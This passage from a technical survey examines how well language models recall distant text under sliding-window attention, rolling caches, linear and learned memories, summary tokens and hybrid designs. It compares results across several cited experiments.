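Muennighoff, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported a measurement in *Prefix Sliding for efficient test-time scaling* that fits Xiao's picture of average influence. They had Qwen3-1.7B write up to 16,384 tokens with a window of 2,048, keeping the prompt readable throughout. Then they recomputed the probabilities of the last 2,048 tokens from only part of the text. When the input was just those 2,048 tokens, the probabilities differed clearly from the originals. Doubling the input to 4,096 tokens removed most of the difference, doubling it again to 8,192 helped slightly, and using all 16,384 was about as good as using 8,192. Text more than three windows before the scored tokens thus made almost no difference on average, although a fact that mattered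 for one prediction could easily go unnoticed in an average over 2,048.

### A passkey at the edge of the window

Kannekanti and colleagues looked for such a fact in November 2026. They used the base version of Mistral 7B v0.1, which had been trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions. In their version of the passkey test, the prompt contained a five-digit key twice, and they measured the distance from the end of the prompt to the nearer mention.

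In 134 trials, they placed the key between 3,600 and 4,600 tokens from the end of the prompt, using 8K-token prompts in 90 trials and 16K-token prompts in 44. Mistral recalled the key in all 72 trials where it was at most 4,089 tokens away and in none of the 62 where it was at least 4,098 tokens away. The 4,096-token window ends between these distances. When the key was just outside the window, the model usually answered with a sequence such as "1234567890". When the key was farther out, it usually answered with "the password" or "the pass key".

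In five trials, the edge of the window fell between the two mentions of the key. The model still gave the right number, but the text it wrote afterwards no longer repeated the words "Remember it", which came between the two mentions.

To test whether the window caused the failures, the researchers loaded the same weights with the window switched off. In 8K prompts, the model then recalled the key in all 59 trials, including at every distance where it had failed before. The same weights could therefore support recall at those distances, and the window mask had caused the failures.

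Longer prompts reversed the result:

| Prompt length | Window on | Window off |
|---|---|---|
| 4K | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| 8K | 8 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| 16K | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| 32K | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

These trials spread the keys evenly over the prompt, so at 16K and 32K only three keys per length were inside the window. The windowed model recalled all of them. Without the window, the model failed even when the key was about 1,650 tokens from the end, and it wrote "Question" over and over. At 16K, twice Mistral's listed context length, full attention has to handle relative distances that never came up in training, while the window keeps all distances below 4,096. Kannekanti and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for the failure but did not test it separately.

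The key was outside the window 92 times across both sets of trials, and the model didn't recall it any of those times, although it was always well within the nominal reach. The filler was artificial, but Assogba and Ren, in earlier work cited by Kannekanti and colleagues, found the same limit of about 4,000 tokens when Mistral had to find a function in program code.

### Codes that outlast their cache entries

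DeLise and Cromelin (2026) found in *Thinking Outside the Box* that some information gets past the window. They tested five models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, the instruction-tuned version of Mistral 7B v0.1, and Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter hybrid model from Meta. During inference, they cut the KV cache of every layer, including those that normally use full attention, to the latest 512 tokens. None of the models was trained for this.

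Each prompt contained a one-token secret code, followed by filler and a question asking for the code. The researchers compared each model's scores for four possible answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. As a control, they had the models process only the last 512 tokens from scratch. The rolling cache covers the same text, but its entries were computed while earlier tokens were still readable.

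The program removes the oldest entry only after processing each new token, so a code one position before the final 512 tokens was still readable at the last step. All five models identified it every time, while the control averaged 24.4%. The program had already removed the entry one position farther back. In a variant with a longer introductory phrase, the researchers moved the code up to ten positions back.

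| Model | 2 positions before the final 512 | 2 positions, longer phrase | 10 positions, longer phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 32% | 30% | near chance |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 47% | 35% | near chance |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82% | 79% | 56% |
| Mistral 7B | 97% | 95% | 89% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 100% | 98% | 96% |

The high scores show that later cache entries held usable information about a code that had left the cache. But that information did not have to be carried across many tokens. The question and answer prompt take up about ten tokens, so when the code was only a few positions outside the final window, it was still in the cache while the model processed the first part of the question. A question token that already encoded what was being asked could read the code directly, and the last token could then read it from that token's cache entry.

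A further experiment removed this shortcut. The prompt first announced that the secret would be whatever followed a marker, such as "<Q3>". The marker and code came 32 to 1,024 filler tokens later, followed by more filler. The results below are for prompts where the code was 32 to 256 positions before the final 512 tokens, so it had left the cache before the question began. With less than a window of filler between announcement and code, Muse Glimmer averaged 95.4% and Mistral 54.2%. With 512 tokens or more, the averages fell to 62.9% and 39.9%, and the other three models were close to chance.

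If a model picks one of the four answers at random whenever it doesn't know the right one, a score of 54.2% means it knew the answer in about 39% of trials, and a score of 39.9% means it knew in about 20%. Mistral's relay was therefore unreliable even when the code was no more than one and a half windows from the end of the prompt.

### Why the two results differ

Mistral never recalled a key from just outside its window in one experiment, but in the other it nearly always identified a code from just outside a smaller window. The second task was much easier. In the first, the model had to write out all five digits in order, which a random guess would get right about once in 90,000 tries. In the second, it only had to score the correct code above three others. The prompt did not list the candidates, so the correct code was presumably the only one of the four that the model had seen, and a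 vague trace of it could be enough.

The experiments also used different weights, with Kannekanti and colleagues testing the base model and DeLise and Cromelin testing the version trained to follow instructions. That training could teach a model to retain information that a prompt marks as important, but neither experiment tested this.

The two experiments also used different window sizes. The passkey experiment used the 4,096-token window Mistral was trained with. The rolling-cache experiment used a 512-token window, and the code was never more than about 770 tokens from the end. Mistral had learned to read directly at that distance. Its later tokens may therefore have copied the code as they would in any text of that length, and only those copies remained after the shortened cache dropped the original.

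Neither team scored four candidate keys in the passkey prompts or had the models write out a five-digit code with the 512-token cache. Either test would show how much of the difference comes from the task. Both results fit an effective reach of between one and a few windows, in which exact recall ends at or near the edge of the window and a weaker trace persists for some distance beyond it. Neither result provides evidence that recall extends to the nominal reach of 32 windows.

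### Attention sinks

A model trained with full attention has a further problem when given a window, because it loses its attention sinks. These are the first few tokens, where its heads put surplus weight, and they are convenient for this because every later token can read them. *what i've been reading* recounts an experiment in which researchers replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, and the model still gave the line breaks a lot of weight.

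Suppose such a sink has a score of 9 and 500 other tokens in the window each score 0. Since e⁹ is about 8,103, the sink gets 8,103/8,603, or 94% of the weight, and the other 500 tokens share 6%. If the sink's value is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the stream. Once the sink leaves the window, the same 500 tokens share 100% of the weight, and the head adds a vector 17 times as large. This happens in many heads and layers at once, so later layers receive input unlike anything in their training.

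Mistral 7B v0.1 was trained with a window and does not break in this way. In the passkey experiment, it still recalled nearby keys at 32K tokens, long after the first tokens had left the window.

Because of this difference, the low rolling-cache scores of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 may partly reflect the loss of the sinks rather than a weaker relay. Both are full-attention models, and DeLise and Cromelin's cache keeps no sinks. DeLise and Cromelin note that the two best models were both designed with windowed layers, and suggest that training with windows might teach a model to pass information on. Repeating the experiment with the first four tokens kept in the cache would be a simple way to test whether losing the sinks lowered the scores.

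Designers can also build the sink into the model. *InfiX-V1* and OpenAI's gpt-oss give each head a learned number b, which enters only the denominator of the softmax:

```
weight of token j    a_j = exp(s_j) / (exp(b) + sum of exp(s_m) over all readable tokens m)
```

The effect is the same as adding an imaginary token with score b and a value of zero. The weights of the real tokens can then add up to less than one, so a head with nothing to contribute can output almost zero wherever the window is.

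### What keeping the first tokens restores

For models that are already trained, the usual remedy is to keep the first few tokens readable, a method Xiao and colleagues published in 2023 as StreamingLLM. Bai and colleagues report that it keeps next-token prediction stable over texts of four million tokens. They also found that methods of this type lose details needed to answer a later question, and that good average prediction does not reveal this loss.

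Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues measured this gap by giving existing full-attention models a window without retraining them, always keeping four sinks. With only 64 readable tokens, the models retained on average 99% of their original score on six benchmarks, most of which consist of short multiple-choice questions. But on school mathematics problems, with five worked examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score fell from 75.6% with full attention to 41.7% with 512 readable tokens and 0% with 64.

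The loss was even larger on needle tests. Llama 3.1 8B found the needle in practically every 4K-token text with full attention, but in only 19% to 23% of them, depending on the type of needle, when it could read 512 tokens. Those 512 tokens are an eighth of the text, so direct access alone would find about 12.5% of the needles if they were evenly spread. Some relaying may account for the higher score, or the needles may have been in favourable places. On a selection of RULER tasks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 98.6% to 22.7%. Keeping the sinks lets the model work normally on the text it can read, but does not restore access to the text between the sinks and the recent window.

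Prefix Sliding, the method of Muennighoff and colleagues, keeps the entire prompt as well as the window. They designed it for models that reason at length before they answer. With a prompt of 100 tokens and a window of 4,096, the model never reads more than 4,196 tokens at a time, however long it reasons. The prompt contains both the sinks and the task. In their comparison on competition mathematics, a model with a plain window stopped improving early as its reasoning grew longer, because it could no longer see the problem it was solving.

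Without any retraining, Prefix Sliding matched the accuracy of full attention on Qwen3-1.7B while running about three times as fast. Its advantage came from writing more tokens in the same time rather than better ones. Muennighoff and colleagues attribute the finding to the kind of text the method discards. Once a model has worked out an intermediate sum, it needs the sum but seldom the steps that led to it, and it can write the sum down again before the sum leaves the window.

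Any sentence in a long document may turn out to matter. If the document is part of the prompt, Prefix Sliding keeps all of it, so the cache grows with the document as it does under full attention. If the document comes after the prefix, the method drops its early pages from the cache like any other text.

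## Can a fixed-size memory stand in for the distant text?

A model can fold each token into a fixed-size memory before the token leaves the window, instead of discarding it. The computation per new token then stays constant, and every token leaves some trace in the memory. Whether that trace is good enough for recall depends on how much the memory can hold and on how the model writes and reads it.

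### How many bits recall needs

Suppose a text contains M independent facts, each with V possible values, and a question at the end may ask for any of them. The facts can then combine in V^M ways. If two different combinations left the memory in the same state, the model would answer every question identically for both, and at least one answer would be wrong. A memory of b bits has 2^b states, so

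```
2^b ≥ V^M,    or    b ≥ M × log2(V)
```

A five-digit key with 90,000 possible values takes about 16.5 bits, and a thousand such keys take about 16,500.

*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this bound that allows for errors. The theorem covers every model whose state after a token depends only on the previous state and the new token. To recall any of N stored items, such a model needs a state whose size in bits grows at least in proportion to N.

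The proof uses two people, Alice and Bob. Alice has a string of N bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. She feeds the model each bit paired with its position, then sends Bob only the model's final state. Bob resumes the model from that state, enters his question, and reads the answer. By an older theorem, the size of Alice's message, and therefore of the model's state, must grow at least in proportion to N, even if Bob only has to be right two-thirds of the time.

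The argument depends only on how much information the memory can hold, so it needs no conjecture about computing time, such as SETH, and a faster algorithm would not change it. Full attention satisfies the bound because its KV cache grows with the text. A smaller memory can be enough if the question comes before the text, since the model then needs to keep only one answer, or if the text is repetitive and so contains few independent facts.

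The bound does not explain why Mistral 7B fails to recall a passkey that has left its window. The model's 512 MiB cache has about 4.3 billion bits, enough for 261 million five-digit keys. If each token were stored as a 15-bit vocabulary number, the cache could hold a 131,072-token text about 2,200 times over. But the rolling buffer uses about a million bits for each of the latest 4,096 tokens and reserves no space for anything older.

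### How linear attention writes and reads

The most common fixed-size memory is linear attention. Like Alman and Song's fast algorithm, it replaces the exponential so that the program can sum over the tokens before it knows the query. The replacement is a product of two feature vectors, φ(q) · φ(k), where φ is a fixed or learned function:

```
write token t    S  ←  S + φ(k_t) v_tᵀ        z  ←  z + φ(k_t)
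read             output  =  (φ(q) · S) / (φ(q) · z)
```

S is a matrix with one row per feature and one column per entry of a value, and z tracks the total weight. Both stay the same size as the text gets longer.

In the following example, the model stores the pairs "A 4", "B 3" and "C 6". Keys have two entries, values are single numbers, and φ leaves its input unchanged.

| Pair | Key | S after writing | z after writing |
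|---|---|---|---|
| A 4 | (1, 0) | (4, 0) | (1, 0) |
| B 3 | (0, 1) | (4, 3) | (1, 1) |
| C 6 | (0.6, 0.8) | (7.6, 7.8) | (1.6, 1.8) |

After two pairs, the query (1, 0) returns 4/1 = 4 and the query (0, 1) returns 3/1 = 3, both correct. After the third pair, the query for A returns 7.6/1.6 = 4.75, the one for B returns 4.33, and the one for C returns 4.5. The key of C overlaps with the other two, so each query now returns a mix of values.

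Softmax attention can suppress the wrong keys even when they overlap in the same way. If the query for A is (10, 0) and we omit the division by √d, the three scores are 10, 0 and 6, and the output is 4.04. Multiplying the query by ten does not change the linear memory's output, because the factor cancels between numerator and denominator.

Two keys avoid interfering with each other only if their feature vectors are perpendicular, and with D features, at most D vectors can all be perpendicular to one another. If the program skips the division by z, the interference in a read with M random keys is roughly √(M/D) times as large as the value itself. With 128 features, the interference is therefore as large as the value after about 128 pairs.

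More features reduce the overlap. Arora and colleagues used the approximation exp(x) ≈ 1 + x + x²/2, which turns a key of 16 numbers into 153 distinct features. Their model, Based, combines layers that use these features with layers that have an exact window of only 64 tokens. They trained it on ten billion tokens and compared it with a full-attention model and with Mamba, a recurrent model, each with about 1.3 billion parameters. The table gives scores in percent. In SWDE the model extracts entries from web pages, in FDA it extracts them from documents of the US Food and Drug Administration, and in SQuAD it answers questions about a short passage.

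| Model | Common sense | SQuAD | SWDE | FDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 47.6 | 36.2 | 42.0 | 73.2 |
| Based | 46.7 | 30.5 | 30.8 | 24.4 |
| Mamba | 46.8 | 28.2 | 25.9 | 12.9 |

On common-sense questions, which have short prompts, the three models are within a point of each other. On FDA, Based found a third as much as full attention did, although it generated text 24 times as fast. The FDA excerpts are 1,920 tokens long, or about 30,000 bits of text. A single Based head with values of 64 numbers has a state of about 157,000 bits at 16-bit precision. Here too, the memory had enough space, but the model did not use it for exact storage.

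### Reading the memory only beyond the window

In Based, linear attention covers the whole text, including the recent tokens. *RATTENTION* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) limits it to the tokens outside the window. For token t, each layer applies ordinary softmax attention to the last W tokens and reads earlier ones from the linear memory as it stood after token t − W. The layer rescales the two outputs to a common size and adds them. Both parts use the same queries, keys and values, so the memory needs no extra projection matrices.

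Wang and colleagues used this layer in three out of every four layers and kept full attention in the fourth. They tested windows from 32 to 2,048 tokens and concluded that 512 tokens were enough to match full attention. Their 12-billion-parameter model, trained on texts of 8,192 tokens, scored 52.9% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and 37.4% on school mathematics. A model with full attention throughout scored 52.4% and 36.7%, and a hybrid with a plain window of 2,048 tokens scored 48.6% and 33.3%.

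They measured recall on RULER with models of three billion parameters, all trained on texts of 4K tokens:

| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 80.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Hybrid, plain window of 2,048 | 73.5 | 6.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Hybrid, memory and window of 1,024 | 73.9 | 53.9 | 40.0 | 20.8 |
| Hybrid, memory and window of 512 | 80.8 | 66.3 | 50.8 | 29.6 |

Either the memory or something that came with it clearly helped with length extrapolation. Part of the gain may come from the smaller window, since the smaller of the two windows with memory did better at every length and the table has no hybrid with a plain window of 512 for comparison. Wang and colleagues suggest that a small window forces the model to learn during training how to handle text beyond it. The full-attention layers could also read every needle directly, so the scores do not measure how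 much the memory itself could recall.

### Windowed against linear attention

In August 2026, Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues compared linear memories with the untrained four-sink window from the previous section, using models without any full-attention layers. Other researchers had made each linear model by replacing the attention in a trained full-attention model, then training it further on between 20 million and 100 billion tokens.

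On the six short benchmarks, a plain window of 64 tokens had the best average for nine of eleven original models. Its lead was larger on recall. LoLCATs, a conversion method that combines a linear memory with a window, found the needle in only 6% to 17% of 4K-token texts when its window was 512 tokens, compared with 19% to 23% for the plain window. On the RULER tasks, the better of two linear conversions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 10.9%, less than half the plain window's score.

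LoLCATs adds a memory to the same window, so it stores more, but it recalls less. This may be because it can read the sinks only through the memory once they leave the window. The additional training may also have weakened the model.

The result is narrower than the paper's title, *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention*, because it covers only converted models. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues write that linear attention needs training from scratch or extensive conversion to show its strengths. They took the LoLCATs scores for the needle test from another paper. The 512-token window also used more memory than the linear models, and smaller windows did not always beat them. On school mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored zero with 64 readable tokens, while one of its linear conversions scored 29.6%.

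### Memories that train while they read

Linear attention adds every new key-value pair in full, whatever the memory already contains. Test-time training instead treats the memory as a small model M that should map each key k to its value v, and improves M by gradient descent on the error ‖M(k) − v‖² as the text comes in.

If M is a single matrix, each step adds only the difference between the new value and what the memory already returns for its key. In the example above, S was (4, 3) before the third pair. The key of C, (0.6, 0.8), then returns 4.8, which is 1.2 too low. Adding 1.2 times the key gives S = (4.72, 3.96), and C now returns 6. But A now returns 4.72 instead of 4, and B returns 3.96 instead of 3, because two features cannot hold three unrelated facts.

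William, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ANCHOR*, added memories of this type, with a small neural network as M, to Llama 3.1 8B with a window of 512 tokens. They converted the model with a short additional training and tested it on the same three kinds of extraction and reading tasks as Based:

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Memory (MB) | SWDE | FDA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | grows | 91.8 | 81.0 | 53.8 |
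| Window only | none | 27.7 | 12.4 | 48.7 |
| LoLCATs | 129 | 19.0 | 1.7 | 32.6 |
| Anchor, a memory in every layer | 201 | 50.5 | 18.6 | 60.5 |
| Anchor, two shared memories | 12.6 | 49.9 | 24.3 | 50.5 |

LoLCATs again did worse than the window alone, but Anchor did better, so a memory can add something to a window even in a converted model. Full attention still found more than three times as many of the FDA entries. The size of the memory was evidently not the limiting factor, since cutting it to a sixteenth barely changed the average. When William and colleagues switched off the memory updates in the 26 middle layers, the model predicted text as well as before, but switching them off in the first two and last four layers made its predictions almost useless.

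Pan and Behrouz (2026), in *Titan-Llama*, start from an exact formula for what a memory has to replace:

```
full output  =  λ × (output from distant tokens)  +  (1 − λ) × (output from local tokens)
```

λ is the share of the attention weight that falls on distant tokens. In the five-token example from the first section, λ is 0.92, because "7" and the first "code" are outside the window. A memory must supply both the distant output and λ, which varies from query to query. Titan-Llama estimates the distant output with a three-layer network and λ with a learned gate.

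They converted only the first four layers of Llama 3.2 1B, the instruction-tuned version, and left full attention in the rest. The converted layers divide the text into blocks of 512 tokens, and each token reads only its own block and the memory. The model's RULER scores fell steeply with length:

| RULER task | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | Full attention, 4K | Full attention, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
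| Single needle | 97.3 | 96.0 | 88.0 | 78.7 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| One needle among decoys | 91.3 | 88.0 | 66.7 | 39.3 | 82.0 | 57.3 |
| Several questions | 96.5 | 90.5 | 70.5 | 34.5 | 99.5 | 83.5 |
| Several values for one keyword | 88.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 53.0 | 99.5 | 70.0 |

The training texts had at most 16K tokens, so the last drop partly reflects poor length extrapolation. But three of the four scores had already fallen by 18 to 21 points between 8K and 16K. Crowding in the memory is a plausible cause, since the model writes more pairs into the same network when the text is longer.

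Without the memory, converting the same four layers reduced every score in the table to zero from 8K onwards, even though the later layers could still read the whole text. The later layers depend on what the first four output for each token, so the memory may have helped mainly by keeping that output usable, while full attention in the later layers retrieved the distant text.

### One summary for every eight tokens

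A memory can also grow, but more slowly than the text. The OneRec Team's *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that inserts a summary token after every chunk of eight tokens. Each summary token attends only to its own chunk. Ordinary tokens attend directly to roughly the last 1,024 tokens and to earlier text only through the summaries. At 131,072 tokens, a layer holds about 17,300 entries, 13% as many as a full cache.

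The cache still grows in proportion to N, so the counting bound does not rule out exact recall, however long the text is. Each summary covers only eight tokens and is not changed by later text, but the model must produce it before the question appears. The model then uses ordinary attention over all the summaries, whereas retrieval methods use one vector per chunk to choose which original tokens to fetch.

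The OneRec Team tested the design by adapting Qwen3-4B with 85 billion tokens of further training and by training a model with 1.9 billion parameters from scratch. The table gives RULER scores at 128K. In every hybrid, one layer in four has full attention.

| Design | Adapted from Qwen3-4B | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries in all layers | 66.8 | 39.3 |
| Hybrid with summaries | 71.7 | 65.4 |
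| Hybrid with a linear memory | 68.0 | 59.9 |
| Hybrid with a plain window | 66.3 | 56.6 |
| Full attention in all layers | 65.9 | 48.8 |

Among the hybrids, summaries did better than fixed-size memories, which did better than having neither. Raising the share of full-attention layers from a quarter to all lowered the score by 6 points in the adapted model and 17 in the other. A possible reason is that summaries leave fewer entries to compete for the softmax weight. The attention score a token needs to get half the weight falls from 11.8 with 131,072 tokens, as in the earlier example, to 9.8 with 17,300 entries.

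This advantage does not hold at 64K, where the adapted full-attention model scored 78.2 and the hybrid with summaries scored 76.0. The training data included sequences in the style of long-context benchmarks, which may have raised all the scores.

The model with summaries in all layers is the most direct test of compression, because none of its layers can read the original distant tokens. After adaptation it did about as well as full attention at 128K, but when trained from scratch it scored nearly 10 points lower. So good summaries seem possible, but their quality depends heavily on training.

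### When compression is enough

Pan and Behrouz tested whether a memory could help Titan-Llama answer questions about long texts and retrieve facts from them. They restricted the model's later layers to local blocks as well, so that information from earlier blocks could reach the answer only through the memory. On QuALITY, which asks multiple-choice questions about long texts, the memory raised accuracy from 26.8% to 35.2%, about halfway to the 43.3% of full attention. On LongHealth, which asks about long clinical documents, it raised accuracy from 15.8% to 32.3%, compared with 54.3% for full attention. But on RULER, the model could not reliably retrieve facts from earlier blocks, with or without the memory.

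The difference fits the counting argument. A multiple-choice question supplies the candidate answers, and a rough impression of the plot may be enough to rule some of them out, but recalling an arbitrary number requires the memory to keep every digit. This problem appears even in the version of Titan-Llama with full attention in its later layers. At 32K tokens, it found every passkey but only 48% of the UUIDs (identifiers of 32 hexadecimal digits), while full attention found 83%.

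A compressed memory is therefore reasonable for tracking topic, style and the general course of a text. It can also hold a few specific facts if the input indicates in advance which ones will matter, as when the instructions come first. It is poorly suited to contracts, program code or medical records, where a later question may concern any name or number and the input doesn't indicate which while the model is writing the memory.

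For such texts, the original tokens have to remain available. Storing 131,072 tokens as token IDs takes only about 240 KiB. Letting the model read them again takes much more memory if their keys and values are kept, or much more computation if these are recomputed.

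## How much do a few full-attention layers recover?

Hybrid models keep the keys and values of the whole text, but only in some of their layers. A few such layers may be enough, because much of recall depends only on nearby tokens. In the five-token example from the first section, marking "7" as following "code" involves only neighbouring tokens, so a windowed layer can do it in a text of any length. Only the lookup has to reach across the text, and one full-attention layer can do that. Once the value of "7" is in the last token's stream, every later layer can use it, with or without a window.

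### Designs in use

Most hybrids repeat a fixed block of layers. Meta's Muse Glimmer repeats three layers with a 2,048-token window and one full-attention layer, according to DeLise and Cromelin. *InfiX-V1* describes a model with 30 layers that use a 512-token window and 12 full-attention layers. Its first layer has full attention, so every windowed layer receives streams already computed from all the text before them. OpenAI's gpt-oss uses a window of only 128 tokens (Cabannes, Beck and colleagues, 2025, *Short window attention enables long-term memorization*). Google's Gemma 3 and the open model Step 3.5 Flash also mix windowed and full-attention layers.

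Recent designs have moved towards smaller windows and fewer full-attention layers, which raises the 1/f limit on what a hybrid can save. Some hybrids with recurrent layers use an even smaller share of full-attention layers. *The Key Handoff* (Kale, Baser and Vishwanath, 2026) counts 28 layers in NVIDIA's Nemotron-H that move information between tokens, of which four are attention layers.

### Which layers carry distant information

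*Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* tests most directly what each kind of layer contributes. It compares seven architectures trained on the same data, one with full attention throughout and six that alternate full-attention layers with more efficient ones. In three of the six, the efficient layers use windowed attention, with windows of 128, 512 or 2,048 tokens. In the other three, they are recurrent layers, using Lightning Attention, Mamba-2 or Gated DeltaNet. All three recurrent types are linear memories whose old contents fade, and Gated DeltaNet also removes what the memory already holds for a key before writing a new value.

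The models came in four main sizes, from 15 to 104 million parameters, excluding embeddings (the tables that turn tokens into vectors). The researchers trained each size with budgets of 100 to 1,000 tokens per parameter. They trained a fifth size, with 477 million parameters, only with full attention or the 128-token window. Training texts were up to 16K tokens long, with equal shares of long and short material.

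Besides average prediction error, the study used LongPPL, which measures error only on tokens that depend on distant text. Llama 3.1 8B identified these tokens in a set of government reports by predicting every token twice, once from the full text and once from a nearby chunk. A token counted if its probability given the full text was above 13.5% and at least 7.4 times its probability given the chunk. About 78 tokens per report, or 0.6%, met both conditions.

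On ordinary web text, all seven architectures had nearly the same error. On LongPPL they differed widely after short training, and the hybrid with the 2,048-token window was clearly the worst. With more training the differences shrank, and all the hybrids approached full attention. For the largest model size, this convergence is mostly projected from curves that the researchers fitted to the smaller models and checked against two of the seven architectures.

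They then took the 104-million-parameter hybrids with the longest training and limited one kind of layer at a time to about 2,048 tokens. Limiting the full-attention layers raised LongPPL sharply in every hybrid, while limiting the windowed or recurrent layers barely changed it. That was guaranteed for the windowed hybrids, because none of their windows exceeds 2,048 tokens. The three recurrent hybrids, however, had memories that could in principle have carried facts from any distance. Resetting those memories so that they covered only the latest 2,000 to 3,000 tokens made little difference, so they evidently held little distant information that the model used. Every attention head had a learned sink, so losing the first tokens is unlikely to explain why limiting the full-attention layers raised LongPPL.

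A second test located the layers at which a distant fact reaches the last token. The researchers hid one of eight possible numbers in 16K-token prompts and trained a simple classifier for each layer to identify the number from the last token's residual stream after that layer. In the hybrids, accuracy rose almost only at full-attention layers in the middle of the model. In the model with full attention throughout, it rose steadily across the middle layers.

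### Large-Window Laziness

The 2,048-token window slowed learning, although window size should hardly matter if the full layers do the distant recall in every hybrid. The researchers call this effect Large-Window Laziness. Suppose a training text repeats a name after 1,500 tokens. With a 2,048-token window, the windowed layers can fetch the earlier mention, so the full layers gain little from learning to do it. With a 128-token window, only the full layers can reach that mention, so every such repetition trains them to retrieve distant tokens.

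Estimates of how strongly each earlier token affects a prediction in Llama 3.1 8B support this account. The influence was still substantial between 512 and 2,048 tokens back and fell to a flat, low level beyond that. A 2,048-token window therefore covers most of what helps predict the next token, while a window below 512 leaves much of it to the full-attention layers.

They also tracked the retrieval heads, the attention heads that reliably attend to the token holding the requested fact. They identified the two strongest in each 104-million-parameter model after training on 200 tokens per parameter, then examined the same heads in earlier checkpoints. In the hybrid with the 2,048-token window, these heads kept their attention spread over many tokens for longer, and their query and key matrices approached their final values more slowly. They developed faster in the hybrids with smaller windows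 and in those with recurrent layers.

This is good evidence that the heads form late but weaker evidence of why, because the influence profile comes from a different model and neither measurement changes the training signal. Changing the window during training is closer to a direct test.

### Short windows and recurrent layers

Cabannes and colleagues ran such a test, mainly on models without full attention. These models alternate windowed layers with recurrent xLSTM layers, so information from far beyond the window has to pass through a fixed-size memory. The main models had 1.4 billion parameters and were trained on 150 billion tokens, in texts of 16K tokens.

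On RULER's single-needle tasks at 131K tokens, models with windows of 128 to 512 tokens found around 30% of the needles, while the model with a 2,048-token window found almost none. Averaged over all lengths and needle tasks, the model with the 128-token window scored 16 points higher than the one with the 2,048-token window. Wang and colleagues had seen a similar pattern in their hybrid with a linear memory.

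However, the smallest window gave the lowest average of the five sizes on short tasks, whose prompts often exceed its 128 tokens. The remedy was to set the window at random for each training batch, to either 128 or 2,048 tokens with equal chances, and to use only 2,048 for the last tenth of training and at test time.

| Test (1.4 billion parameters) | Trained with 128 | Trained with both | Trained with 2,048 |
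|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks, xLSTM | 39.8 | 40.8 | 40.9 |
| LongBench, xLSTM | 10.7 | 11.8 | 11.1 |
| BABILong, xLSTM | 4.7 | 9.4 | 7.3 |
| Needles, several questions, Gated DeltaNet | 40.6 | 40.9 | 28.8 |
| LongBench, Gated DeltaNet | 9.1 | 9.9 | 11.4 |
| BABILong, Gated DeltaNet | 3.7 | 7.2 | 9.0 |

On needle tests, the varied training did about as well as the short window, even though the model used the long window at test time. So the harm came from having the long window available throughout training, not from using it at test time. Results on LongBench and BABILong, which test reading and reasoning over long texts, are less clear. With Gated DeltaNet as the recurrent layer, the fixed 2,048-token window scored highest on both, but all these scores are low, so small differences may mean little.

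In a smaller test, Cabannes and colleagues found that larger windows also lowered needle scores when the other layers had full attention. But they trained the 1.4-billion-parameter models on only about 107 tokens per parameter, close to the smallest budget in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, where the gaps between windows were widest. Longer training might have narrowed the gaps in this test too.

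Recurrent layers carried almost no distant information in one of the two studies and all of it in the other. These results are consistent if distant recall develops in whichever layers can access the text most exactly. A compressed memory adds little alongside full attention, but it is the model's only source of distant information when there is no full attention.

### Removing the position signal from the full layers

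Removing RoPE from the full-attention layers while keeping it in the windowed ones also improved recall. A plausible reason is that a head with RoPE has to learn to recognise the same match at thousands of distances, whereas without RoPE the attention score depends only on the residual streams at the two positions being compared. The windowed layers still supply the local word order. The study did not test this explanation separately.

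The researchers trained three designs at two sizes on about 100 billion tokens each. They then trained the larger models on another 5 billion tokens, in texts of 32K tokens. The parameter counts in the table include embeddings.

| Model | RULER, 16K | Needle tasks only, 16K | RULER, 32K | Needle tasks only, 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **217 million parameters** | | | | |
| Full attention | 25.1 | 36.0 | | |
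| Hybrid, window of 128 | 35.3 | 49.6 | | |
| Same hybrid, NoPE in full layers | 44.8 | 67.8 | | |
| **665 million parameters** | | | | |
| Full attention | 47.2 | 67.1 | 43.9 | 62.6 |
| Hybrid, window of 128 | 46.1 | 65.9 | 41.9 | 60.2 |
| Same hybrid, NoPE in full layers | 52.9 | 82.3 | 47.0 | 70.4 |

Within each model size, average scores on 19 short benchmarks differed by less than one point. At the larger size, the ordinary hybrid was within 2.5 points of full attention on every measure in the table, although half its layers could attend to only 128 tokens.

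NoPE seems to help only on needle tasks. If the RULER score is a plain average of the suite's 13 tasks, subtracting the eight needle tasks gives the average for the other five, which cover variable tracking, word counting and question answering. In the larger model at 16K, NoPE raised the needle average by 16 points but lowered the average for the other five from about 14 to about 6. The same calculation gives a drop at the smaller size and at 32K.

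All of these models have fewer than a billion parameters, and they trained on 16K-token texts from the start, whereas developers usually train on short texts first and extend the length later. The delay from large windows and the gain from NoPE may therefore not carry over to a model as large as Muse Glimmer, which has 30 billion parameters.

### Replacing more of the full layers

The same study compared using full attention in every second layer with using it in every fourth, with a 128-token window in the other layers. Ordinary prediction error was almost identical. In the smallest models, LongPPL was worse with fewer full-attention layers, but the gap closed as the models grew. The smallest model has ten layers, so one in four leaves only two or three with full attention. The number of full-attention layers may therefore matter more than their share.

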